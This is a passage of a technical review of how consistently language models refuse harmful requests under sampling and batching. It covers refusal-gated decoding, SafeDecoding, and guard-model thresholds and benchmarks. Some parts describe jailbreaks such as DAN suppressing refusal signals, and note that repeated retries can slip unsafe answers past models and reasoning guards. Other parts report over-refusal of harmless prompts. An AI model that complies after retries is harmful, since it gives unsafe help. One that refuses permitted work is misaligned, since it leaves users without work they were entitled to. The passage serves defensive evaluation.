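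Batch-invariant kernels are slower than ordinary ones. In the lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS has since built the approach into SGLang.

### How often batching changes a refusal

The rounding effect is harmless when it changes a word in a biography, but it matters how often it turns a refusal into an answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this by sending the same prompts at a temperature of 0 in batches of different sizes. The prompts were a mix of safety prompts, such as harmful requests, and ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control.

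In the first test, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and the labels on ordinary questions in 0.14%. This difference is weak evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. In most of the others, the automatic scorer had misread a change such as a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary questions, but it depends on a single reviewer's judgment.

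A larger test with 15 models found no general difference between safety prompts and ordinary questions. Depending on the model, between zero and 2.39% of safety labels changed. Of the changes with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The best predictor of a model's fragility was how often batching changed its text at all (correlation 0.91). The type of safety training had no detectable effect.

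Kadadekar then reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first test. With ordinary kernels, 22 labels flipped, and with batch-invariant kernels none did. This is good evidence that rounding caused those flips, at least for these small models on one type of processor and one serving program.

Another test varied which requests shared a batch. It found no overall effect on refusals, though it could have detected only a change of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers. This pattern is worth testing on a larger sample, but 31 cases are too few to justify routing requests differently.

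*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a larger effect. Between repeated greedy runs, only 12% to 58% of responses matched exactly, and refusal verdicts changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the models' overall scores barely moved and didn't reflect how often individual verdicts changed.

These figures are hard to compare with Larsen's 5% to 12% at the same temperature, because Larsen's count any disagreement among five answers, include partial answers and contain the judge's errors. Kadadekar's corrected rate comes closest to isolating batching's effect on refusals. On that evidence, batching does change refusals, but rarely, and for most services random sampling at ordinary temperatures will matter far more.

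### How far the results apply to frontier models

These tests mostly used small models. Frontier models have had much more safety training and usually run with a system prompt, while Larsen's models ran without one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Tests without a system prompt may therefore overstate how often a finished product fails.

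Newer models do not always refuse more consistently. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Published safety scores for frontier models are usually averages, so they have the weakness described above. For example, OpenAI's 99.8% average for GPT-6 Astra on severe biology requests could mean that each request has a 0.2% chance of failing, or that one request in 500 always fails. In the first case, a user who sent one request 50 times would have about a 10% chance of getting an unsafe answer. In the second, retrying any of the other requests would never produce one.

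Few studies repeat an identical prompt on a recent commercial model. One exception, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), asked models to score a pseudoscientific statement about human genetics. Through the API, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of tests and 3 of 20 in another. Even at a temperature of 0, it refused on some runs and gave a score on others. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused in 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web, but the same version gave a score every time through the API. These results come from a single borderline prompt, so they show only that large commercial models can vary in this way.

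*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) covers more requests but changes the wording. It uses three differently worded versions of each of 300 requests, which range from harmless to clearly harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 behaved consistently across the versions for 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 for 75%. Since the wording changed as well as the random draw, the differences between versions probably overstate the variation from sampling alone.

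Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time, and concluded that refusals are rarely a toss-up. This evidence is weak because three responses per request can produce a refusal rate of only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so hardly any request could have landed between 40% and 60%.

The best recent evidence on repeated runs comes from *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as agents with tools in simulated workplaces, such as a finance office. Another model played a user who pushed for an action that the rules prohibited. *BLINDSPOT* ran each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times and counted the combinations that led to at least one unsafe outcome. The last column of the table shows what ten runs would have produced if every combination had the same chance of failure and the runs were independent.

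| Model | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs, if uniform and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | 16% | 20% | 26% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 35% | 42% | 51% | 93% |

The actual figures rise much more slowly than the formula predicts, which suggests that failures cluster in certain combinations while many others rarely or never fail. Even so, a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed only about 3 in 11 of the combinations that failed at least once in ten runs.

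Some of this variation comes from the simulated user, which also samples its messages and adapts them to each reply, so no two runs are the same conversation. When Asif and colleagues stopped the simulated user from seeing the replies, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 4% to 1%.

Frontier models therefore also vary between tries, but Larsen's figures of 18% to 28% should not be applied to them. Developers whose provider fixes the temperature can't switch to greedy decoding, but they can still measure the variation by sampling their most worrying prompts repeatedly, with their own system prompt. To be 95% confident that the model complies with a given prompt less than 2% of the time, they would need to see 149 refusals in a row.

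## Fixing the refusal before sampling begins

An operator that runs its own model can first check whether the model would refuse under deterministic decoding, and only then let it sample. *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, by researchers at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a way to do this for operators who want a high temperature, for instance to get varied stories, without losing refusals.

The model in the earlier example, which chose between "I", "Sure" and "Here", opened with a refusal only 62.9% of the time at a temperature of 2, although greedy decoding would refuse every time. The method uses greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse and the high temperature for everything else.

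### A greedy draft

The simplest version writes a complete greedy answer first. If that answer is a refusal, the user gets it. If not, the system throws it away and samples a new one, so ordinary requests take almost twice as long. Refusal-gated decoding saves most of that time by stopping the greedy draft as soon as it no longer looks like a refusal:

1. The model processes the prompt and stores the intermediate results, so it can start a second answer without processing the prompt again.
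2. It begins a greedy draft. After each of the first three tokens, the system compares the draft with a list of known refusal openings. The draft matches if it could still grow into a listed opening, as "I" could grow into "I cannot", or if it already starts with a complete one.
3. At the first mismatch, the system discards the draft and samples an answer from the original prompt.
4. If the draft still matches after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. A later mismatch also leads to sampling. If the draft matches until it ends or reaches the length limit (128 tokens in the tests), the system returns it as the answer.

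Let $R(x)$ be 1 if the draft for request $x$ matches to the end and 0 if it doesn't. Write $g(x)$ for the greedy answer and $S_T(x)$ for an answer sampled at temperature $T$. The user then receives

$$Y(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } R(x) = 1 \\ S_T(x) & \text{if } R(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The random draw does not affect $R(x)$, so the same request should take the same route every time, apart from rare changes caused by rounding.

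When the system releases a request, the answer has exactly the sampling distribution it would have had without the method, because the system decides on the route before sampling and discards the whole draft. If it kept the draft's first word and sampled from there, a story request whose greedy draft began with "Once" would always get a story beginning with "Once". If it sampled first and rejected some answers, the rest would no longer follow the original probabilities.

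The list of openings combines a public list, some handwritten additions and 2 to 20 openings learned for each model. To find the learned openings, the researchers collected answers to 1,000 training prompts and used WildGuard, a guard model (a language model trained to label requests or answers), to mark the refusals. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the answers that began with it were refusals. This threshold excludes "I can help", even though a few refusals start that way.

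### One refused prompt and one answered prompt

Suppose someone asks Qwen 2.5 7B for instructions to build a bomb. Of this model's 91 greedy refusals to harmful prompts in one test set, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I", so the draft probably does too. The draft matches at "I", then at "I'm", then at "I'm sorry". It continues to the end of a short refusal, which the system returns. A user who sends the request 50 times gets the same refusal each time.

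Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen Python process, and the draft starts with "To". No listed opening starts that way, so the system discards the draft after generating one extra token and samples the answer from the bare prompt. That answer might begin with "You can", "Open" or "To".

Comparing the sampled answer with the list of refusal openings would work less well, because a high temperature changes how a model words its refusals. On harmful prompts that Qwen 2.5 refused under greedy decoding, 72.5% of its sampled answers began with a listed opening at a temperature of 1, but only 47.3% did at a temperature of 2. Most of the other answers were still refusals, but with less familiar wording.

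### Reading the refusal from the prompt

A variant of the method can often skip the draft. Once the model has processed the prompt, a small classifier reads the activations $h(x)$ at the prompt's last token and estimates the probability that the greedy answer will be a refusal:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

The score comes from a simple activation probe, a logistic classifier whose weights $w$ and constant $b$ are learned in training. If the score is at or above an upper threshold, the system returns the greedy answer, even if its wording would not have matched the list. If the score is at or below a lower threshold, the system samples immediately. For any score in between, it writes the draft as before.

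The researchers trained each probe on 1,000 prompts, labelled by whether the model's greedy answer was a refusal, and used 500 others to set the thresholds. The upper threshold protects against returning a greedy answer that isn't a refusal. It is the lowest value for which at least 98% of the prompts scoring above it drew real refusals, counting only prompts that the text comparison would have released. The lower threshold protects against losing refusals, and is the highest value that lets at most 0.5% of them skip the draft.

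For Qwen 2.5, the thresholds were 0.97 and 0.21. On the 500 prompts, the upper one recovered 17 of the 44 refusals that the text comparison had missed. The lower one sent 271 prompts straight to sampling, including one that the model would have refused. For Llama 3.1 8B, no upper threshold reached 98%, partly because the text comparison had missed only eight refusals, so the researchers disabled that shortcut.

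The probes ranked prompts with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5. The high scores may be partly because a probe at the last prompt token can pick up the opening that the model is about to write. As *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out, the activations there are one linear step away from the logits of the first answer token.

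The activations also carry information about the output that follows. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse, and let the probes abstain when their confidence was low. On a set of malicious and harmless prompts, the probe made a prediction for 83% of them, and over 90% of its predictions were right. Across their tasks, predictions were less accurate for longer outputs.

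The Thoughtworks tests had reasoning switched off. For reasoning models, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a probe at the first reasoning token predicted the final refusal with an AUROC of 0.840 to 0.948, which is good but leaves more doubtful cases. A greedy draft would probably save little time on such a model, since it would have to generate a long chain of thought before reaching the opening of the answer.

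Predicting a refusal is also different from detecting harm, which other activation probes do. *HARC* (2026) found that the DAN jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt but left the separate harmfulness signal intact. A probe that predicts refusals would correctly forecast that the model will comply, so the system would let the prompt through. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that refusals on safety grounds clustered separately from those where the model lacked an ability or the question was too vague, so a probe trained on one group may miss the other.

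A developer willing to train the model can build in a score instead. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) taught a Llama 3 model to start each response with a marker that labels it as a refusal or an ordinary answer. The system compares the probability of the refusal marker with a threshold, which the operator can change without retraining. They also trained versions with a separate marker for each of five kinds of refusal. The marker makes a refusal very likely, but the model still has to write the refusal, and Jain and colleagues note that it doesn't always do so.

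### What the tests found

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* covers seven open Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its 2,650 prompts came from three public sets, JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak, and about half deserved a refusal. Each model answered every prompt with ten random seeds at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and three guard models labelled the answers by majority vote.

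The main measure is how often the system still gives a coherent refusal at a high temperature to prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, the average was 91.9% with ordinary sampling and 98.3% with refusal-gated decoding.

Refusal-gated decoding helps more when a user keeps trying. With ordinary sampling at that temperature, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Refusal-gated decoding cut this to 1.5% to 11.9%. Even at a temperature of 1, a much more common setting, the share fell from 3.2–17.2% to 1.3–9.6%.

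The researchers also tried three classifiers in place of the draft: two guard models that judge the prompt, LlamaGuard-4 and Shieldstral, and a polynomial activation probe trained to detect harmful prompts. When a classifier flagged a prompt, the system used greedy decoding rather than blocking the prompt. Otherwise, it sampled. The ranges in the table cover the seven models.

| Method | Greedy refusals kept at T = 2 (WildJailbreak) | Other prompts left to normal sampling (JailbreakBench) | Time per answered request, relative to ordinary sampling |
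|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84.0–94.9% | 100% | 1 |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 90.6–96.7% | 86.5–93.5% | 1.045–1.187 |
| Shieldstral | 94.7–98.4% | 47.4–59.7% | 1.011–1.031 |
| Polynomial probe | 94.9–98.7% | 22.7–39.5% | 1.006–1.018 |
| Full greedy answer first | 95.2–99.1% | 98.7–100% | 1.933–1.987 |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 95.2–99.1% | 98.7–100% | 1.022–1.043 |
| Variant with activation probe | 95.6–98.2% | 98–100% | 1.000–1.005 |

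Refusal-gated decoding kept as many refusals as generating the full greedy answer, but increased waiting time by 2% to 4% instead of nearly 100%. The probe variant added almost no waiting time, although for six of the models the researchers computed the activations beforehand and excluded the probe's work from the timing. On Llama, where they included that work, waiting time increased by 0.2%.

The table measures each method's agreement with the model's own greedy decision, whether or not that decision was right, so it doesn't show which method is best at recognising harm. If a model greedily answers a request for malware and Shieldstral flags the request, Shieldstral is correct, but the test counts this as an error. The harmless half of JailbreakBench also covers the same topics as the harmful half, which makes false alarms likely. A false alarm here only reduces the variety of responses,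 because the user still gets the greedy answer.

The labels are imperfect. Three of the researchers read 50 answers, and their majority verdict matched the guard models' on 45. The guard models had labeled the other five as refusals, but most of the readers disagreed.

### The refusals it still loses

Refusal-gated decoding loses a refusal when the text comparison misses it and the sampled answer then does not refuse. For Qwen 2.5, the comparison missed 20.3% of greedy refusals, but only about a fifth of the resulting samples failed to refuse, so the overall loss was 4.3%. For Llama 3.1, the comparison missed just 2.5%, and about 40% of those samples failed to refuse, for an overall loss of 1.1%.

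Across all the models, the comparison missed 715 of 8,512 greedy refusals. Of these misses, 37% opened with a deflection such as "I'm here to provide factual information". Another 26% began by disputing the request, for instance by pointing out that it was illegal, and 25% refused outright in words that weren't on the list, such as "No, I cannot". Only 4% offered to help and declined later. In another 3%, the live draft opened differently from the earlier greedy answer, which can happen because the serving software's greedy output isn't perfectly repeatable.

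A looser comparison could catch some of these. For example, if the draft reads "I think", the system could check whether "I cannot" was also fairly probable and, if so, continue from "I cannot" instead. On Llama, this raised the share of WildJailbreak refusals kept from 98.5% to 99.3%. But on JailbreakBench, where the strict version already kept every refusal, the share of prompts handled correctly fell from 89.4% to 84.0%, so the researchers stayed with the strict version.

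### Changing the probabilities instead

Other methods still let the model's token probabilities determine whether it refuses, but shift them towards safety. The best known is *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024), which reports that when a jailbreak succeeds, words such as "Sorry" are often still among the model's top candidates for the first token, behind "Sure". The method raises the probability of those words.

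It needs a second version of the model, called the expert, which they fine-tune on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For each of the first two tokens, the system takes the candidates that both versions rank highly and gives candidate $v$ the weight

$$P(v) = p(v) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(v) - p(v)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability and $\alpha$, set to 3 in their tests, controls the strength of the correction. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 0.60 and "I" 0.30, and the expert gives each 0.45. The weights become $0.60 - 3 \times 0.15 = 0.15$ for "Sure" and $0.30 + 3 \times 0.15 = 0.75$ for "I". A model that preferred to comply by two to one now prefers to refuse by five to one. On a harmless request the two versions should mostly agree, and the formula changes little.

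Two of the attacks had always succeeded on Vicuna 7B, a weakly protected model from 2023. SafeDecoding cut their success rates to 4% and 0%, and slowed text generation by only 7%. But in 31 of 250 answers the model refused and then complied, because the method only affects the first two tokens. Refusal-gated decoding shares this weakness, because it returns any greedy draft that starts with a listed opening, whatever follows. *SafeThinker* (2026) extends SafeDecoding by giving the expert full control of a token whenever the two versions disagree strongly.

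The Thoughtworks researchers compared SafeDecoding with their own method on Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2, this time counting whether each prompt got the response it deserved:

| | Ordinary sampling | Refusal-gated decoding | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused: JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| Harmful prompts refused: XSTest | 91.3% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Harmful prompts refused: WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
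| Harmless prompts answered: JailbreakBench | 88.1% | 86.4% | 33.9% |
| Harmless prompts answered: XSTest | 88.5% | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| Harmless prompts answered: WildJailbreak | 93.0% | 91.9% | 70.9% |

SafeDecoding refused far more of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, but it also refused most of the harmless JailbreakBench ones. Some of this over-refusal may come from using an expert made for Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, as it was the only official one. Xu and colleagues found little loss of helpfulness, but they tested general questions, not harmless ones that sound dangerous.

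### What the method leaves unchanged

Refusal-gated decoding keeps every greedy refusal, including the wrongful ones. With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 2, Gemma 4 E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 68.5% with refusal-gated decoding. The rate fell because ordinary sampling sometimes answered questions that greedy decoding refused. Users could retry those questions under ordinary sampling, but refusal-gated decoding returns the same refusal every time.

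Correcting a model's refusal decisions requires a probe trained to predict whether the model should refuse, not whether it will. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines such a probe with fixed rules and overrules the model's first answer only when the evidence against it is strong. On three small models, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 12 to 44 percentage points. Results on harmless prompts were mixed, and wrongful refusals on XSTest rose for all three models. The system can impose a refusal by itself, but to undo one it has to get another answer from the same model, which may refuse again.

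The Thoughtworks researchers state that their method adds no protection where the model's greedy answer already complies. They leave those cases to the model's training or to a separate moderation layer. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 refused only 73.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. On the rest, the draft did not match a refusal opening, so the model sampled its answer as usual.

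## Guard models and thresholds

A second model, usually a guard model, can block a harmful request that the main model would answer. The guard model writes its label of "safe" or "unsafe" as text, so sampling the label introduces the same randomness as sampling the main model's decision to refuse. The operator can avoid this by comparing the label's probability with a threshold.

### From a conversation to a score

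*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first guard model, whose format later guard models followed. The model's input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's answer, the conversation, and the required output format. The model's first output token must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories.

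The operator doesn't need to let the model write that token. Let $z_u$ and $z_s$ be the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". Ignoring every other token, the harm score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

With logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score $s$ is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, so a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5 blocks the request and a threshold of 0.8 allows it. The rule $s \geq \tau$ is equivalent to blocking when the ratio of the "unsafe" probability to the "safe" probability is at least $\tau/(1-\tau)$. In this example the ratio is $e^{2-1}$, or 2.72, and the minimum ratio for blocking is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 4 at a threshold of 0.8.

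If the operator sampled the label at a temperature of 1 instead, this request would pass 27% of the time, and a user who sent it five times would have a 79% chance of getting it through. Greedy decoding would always label it "unsafe", but it is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 that the operator could not change.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers using Llama Guard 4 to leave out the answer when they check a request, and to include the request along with the answer when they check an answer, because the request provides context.

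When a guard model judges an answer, the user's request can dominate its verdict. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, asked Llama Guard 3 to judge answers that consisted of a single space. On average, it gave "safe" a probability of 62.9% when the request was safe and 16.4% when it was unsafe. A blank answer is harmless, so the model was largely judging the request. Relying on the request probably makes the verdict vary less between sampled answers, but it may also lead the model to block refusals and other harmless answers to harmful requests.

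### Setting the threshold

An operator can choose a threshold by deciding what false positive rate to accept, meaning the share of harmless requests that are wrongly blocked. For a rate of 0.5%, the operator collects and scores 10,000 harmless requests, then sets the threshold at the 50th highest score. If that score is 0.62, the 50 requests that score 0.62 or higher are blocked.

The sample has to be large, because only its highest scores matter. With 200 requests, the threshold would depend on a single score. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee for this procedure. If the target rate is $q$ and the sample contains $m$ harmless requests, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$

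$$\text{false positive rate} \leq q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 10,000 requests and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.9%, nearly four times the target. This is a worst-case bound, but ordinary sampling error would leave the true rate between about 0.36% and 0.64%. Neither figure puts a bound on how many harmful requests get through, which the operator has to measure with harmful examples.

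The sample also has to contain only harmless requests. If the operator takes 10,000 requests straight from live traffic and ten of them are harmful, those ten will probably be among the 50 highest-scoring requests. A threshold that blocks those 50 then sets the overall flag rate at 0.5%, but it blocks only about 40 harmless requests, so the false positive rate is about 0.4%.

Even a well-chosen threshold fits only the traffic it was chosen on. Suppose a hospital joins the service and its nurses send a tenth of the harmless requests, many of them about overdoses. If 8% of the nurses' requests score above 0.62, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1.25% ($0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 8\%$) with the same guard model and threshold. To return to 0.5%, the operator would have to raise the threshold and miss more harmful requests. A separate threshold for the hospital might be better.

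*Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that this is likely when developers set thresholds on curated instruction datasets, which can differ substantially from what real users send. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) measured a large shift in the false-alarm rate of a simpler check, which scores agents' replies by text similarity. The researchers chose a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the stricter threshold had also reduced the number of genuine problems caught from 11 of 19 to one. Even in a sample as small as 192, a true false-alarm rate of 2% would rarely produce zero alarms, so most of the increase must come from the change in the tasks.

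### From Llama Guard to Shieldstral

Llama Guard had 7 billion parameters and covered six categories of harm, including violence, sexual content and criminal planning. Meta's testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the company trained the model on three-quarters of them. To make the model follow the category list in its input, the researchers sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". A developer could therefore remove or add categories without retraining, though the model had been trained only on Meta's categories.

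Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text, and comes with 14 categories and the same output format. project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, reports Meta's own tests on answers. In English, the model caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. A false positive rate of 11% would block about 110,000 of every million harmless answers. Meta's test set probably contains far more borderline material than ordinary traffic, so the rate in ordinary traffic should be lower, but an operator would have to measure it.

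Reasonable policies differ on what counts as unsafe, so Alibaba's Qwen team built a guard model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and also names a category, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The model comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and supports 119 languages and dialects. To find controversial examples, the team split its training data in half. On each half it trained a strict model and a lenient one by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then used both to label the other half. It marked an example as controversial when the two models gave different labels. An operator can block controversial text (strict mode) or allow it (loose mode), which amounts to choosing between two thresholds.

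The Qwen team also released a streaming version, which labels each token as the main model writes it. It adds small classifiers to the guard model's last layer and doesn't have to reprocess the answer at every step. It flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so that one stray token doesn't stop the answer. It scores about two points lower than the ordinary version. In 86% of 813 test answers, the first flagged token fell in the sentence where human readers had marked the start of the problem. Constitutional Classifiers also check answers while the model writes.

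OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, has versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a written policy with each request, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for subtle topics, risks with too few labelled examples to train a classifier, and cases where speed matters less than a well-explained label.

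The approach has clear limits. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies at once, and a result counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Because reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute, the company uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its internal equivalent examines.

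Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters, handles text and images, and runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and can add an instruction about how strict to be. The model computes the harm score in a single pass, with no reasoning, using the formula above with "yes" and "no" in place of "unsafe" and "safe".

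*Shieldstral* (2026) pairs the same text with different questions to teach its model to follow the question. A message urging someone to burn down an occupied house gets "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about a related category that it doesn't violate. On a test of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral's F1 score, explained below, was 91.3%, against 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. The larger model reasons and is nearly seven times the size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

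Shieldstral takes one question per call. An operator with ten separate policies has to either run it ten times or combine them into one broad question and lose the separate scores. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* adds that the company offers no hosted version, so developers have to run the model themselves.

### What the benchmark results show

Most guard-model benchmarks report an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard model blocks:

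$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0*, the model's public card, compares the four current designs on the same tests. The figures are F1 scores as percentages.

| Test | Shieldstral (3B) | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests: WildGuardTest | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 74.3 |
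| Requests: ToxicChat | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 51.0 |
| Requests: OpenAI Moderation | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| Requests: HarmBench | 99.4 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 97.9 |
| Requests in 28 languages: RTP-LX | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 43.9 |
| Answers: WildGuardTest | 80.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 66.8 |
| Answers: BeaverTails | 85.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 69.8 |
| Answers: Aegis 2.0 | 87.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 | 64.7 |

Shieldstral performs well for its size, although gpt-oss-safeguard does much better on multilingual requests. Mistral's figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are credible, since OpenAI itself measured 82.9% on its own moderation set and 79.9% on ToxicChat.

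The comparison is less fair to Qwen3Guard, because Mistral averaged the scores of Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes. The Qwen team instead counted whichever mode scored higher on each test, which gives the 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0% on seven sets of English requests. But an operator has to choose one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of an older guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen.

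Strict mode scores higher than loose mode on Aegis (91.4% against 76.0%) but lower on OpenAI Moderation (68.8% against 81.3%), because the people who labelled the two sets applied different standards. A high score therefore partly means that a guard model matches the labellers' policy. An operator with a different policy needs its own labelled examples.

Some sets say nothing about false alarms. HarmBench's requests are all harmful, so a guard model that blocked everything would score 100%.

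F1 also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. A guard model with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 92% on a test set that is half harmful. In traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same model has a precision of 1.8% and an F1 score of 3.5%. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore perform very differently in a real service. An operator needs to know the miss rate at a false positive rate it can accept, which the usual tables, with Shieldstral's threshold fixed at 0.5, don't include.

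### Guard models that reason

A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard samples its reasoning before it gives a label, which brings randomness back into the check. Reading the label's probability doesn't remove it, because that probability depends on the reasoning that came before. If $r$ is a chain of reasoning and $s(x, r)$ is the harm score that follows it, the chance of a block is

$$P(\text{block} \mid x) = \sum_{r:\ s(x,r) \geq \tau} \pi(r \mid x)$$

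Suppose that for one harmful request, 70% of the chains end in a score of 0.95 and 30% in a score of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the check blocks the request 70% of the time, so a user who sends it five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once.

Tests suggest that most verdicts are steadier than this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a test in which a reasoning guard model judged the same inputs five times at a moderate temperature. On text, two reasoning chains for the same input led to different verdicts 2.5% of the time. Like the averages for refusals, this figure doesn't show how the disagreement is spread across requests. It could mean that one request in 20 is equally likely to get either verdict and the rest never change, in which case persistent users could find requests that pass on a retry.

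*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small general-purpose model, 1,000 times on each of 100 disputed moderation cases. At a temperature of 0.1, no decision changed between runs of the same case, although the model's reasoning was unstable in half the cases.

The simplest way for an operator to reduce the remaining variation is greedy decoding, which produces one chain of reasoning and so one verdict. It doesn't work perfectly on shared servers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two general models as judges of other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The rounding effect described earlier probably caused the remaining flips. Greedy decoding also commits the operator to the verdict of a single chain, even if that verdict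 is wrong.

Another remedy is to sample several chains and take a majority vote. In the example above, a vote of five raises the chance of a block from 70% to 84% but takes five times the compute. A user who tries five times would still get through at least once 59% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever verdict is more common, so if only 30% of the chains led to a block, a vote of five would cut the chance of a block to 16%.

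The third option is to drop the reasoning and read the score directly, as Shieldstral does. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* makes a good case for this on text, where the reasoning seldom changed the verdict and a guard model without it was about 100 times as fast. The reasoning model's overall lead came from two image sets. A direct score is therefore the better default for high-volume text checks. Reasoning is easier to justify for the few cases where a faster check gives an unclear result, or for a new policy with no training examples.

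None of these remedies protects against changes in the policy's wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case that a judge model labelled unsafe on every rerun. The verdict changed to safe when the researchers moved an exception irrelevant to the case to the front of the policy. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases where the new wording meant the same as the old. The researchers treat these percentages as upper limits, since moving a clause can change its emphasis. An operator who edits a policy should therefore rerun its tests, even if the edit seems cosmetic.

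### Whether the score means what it says

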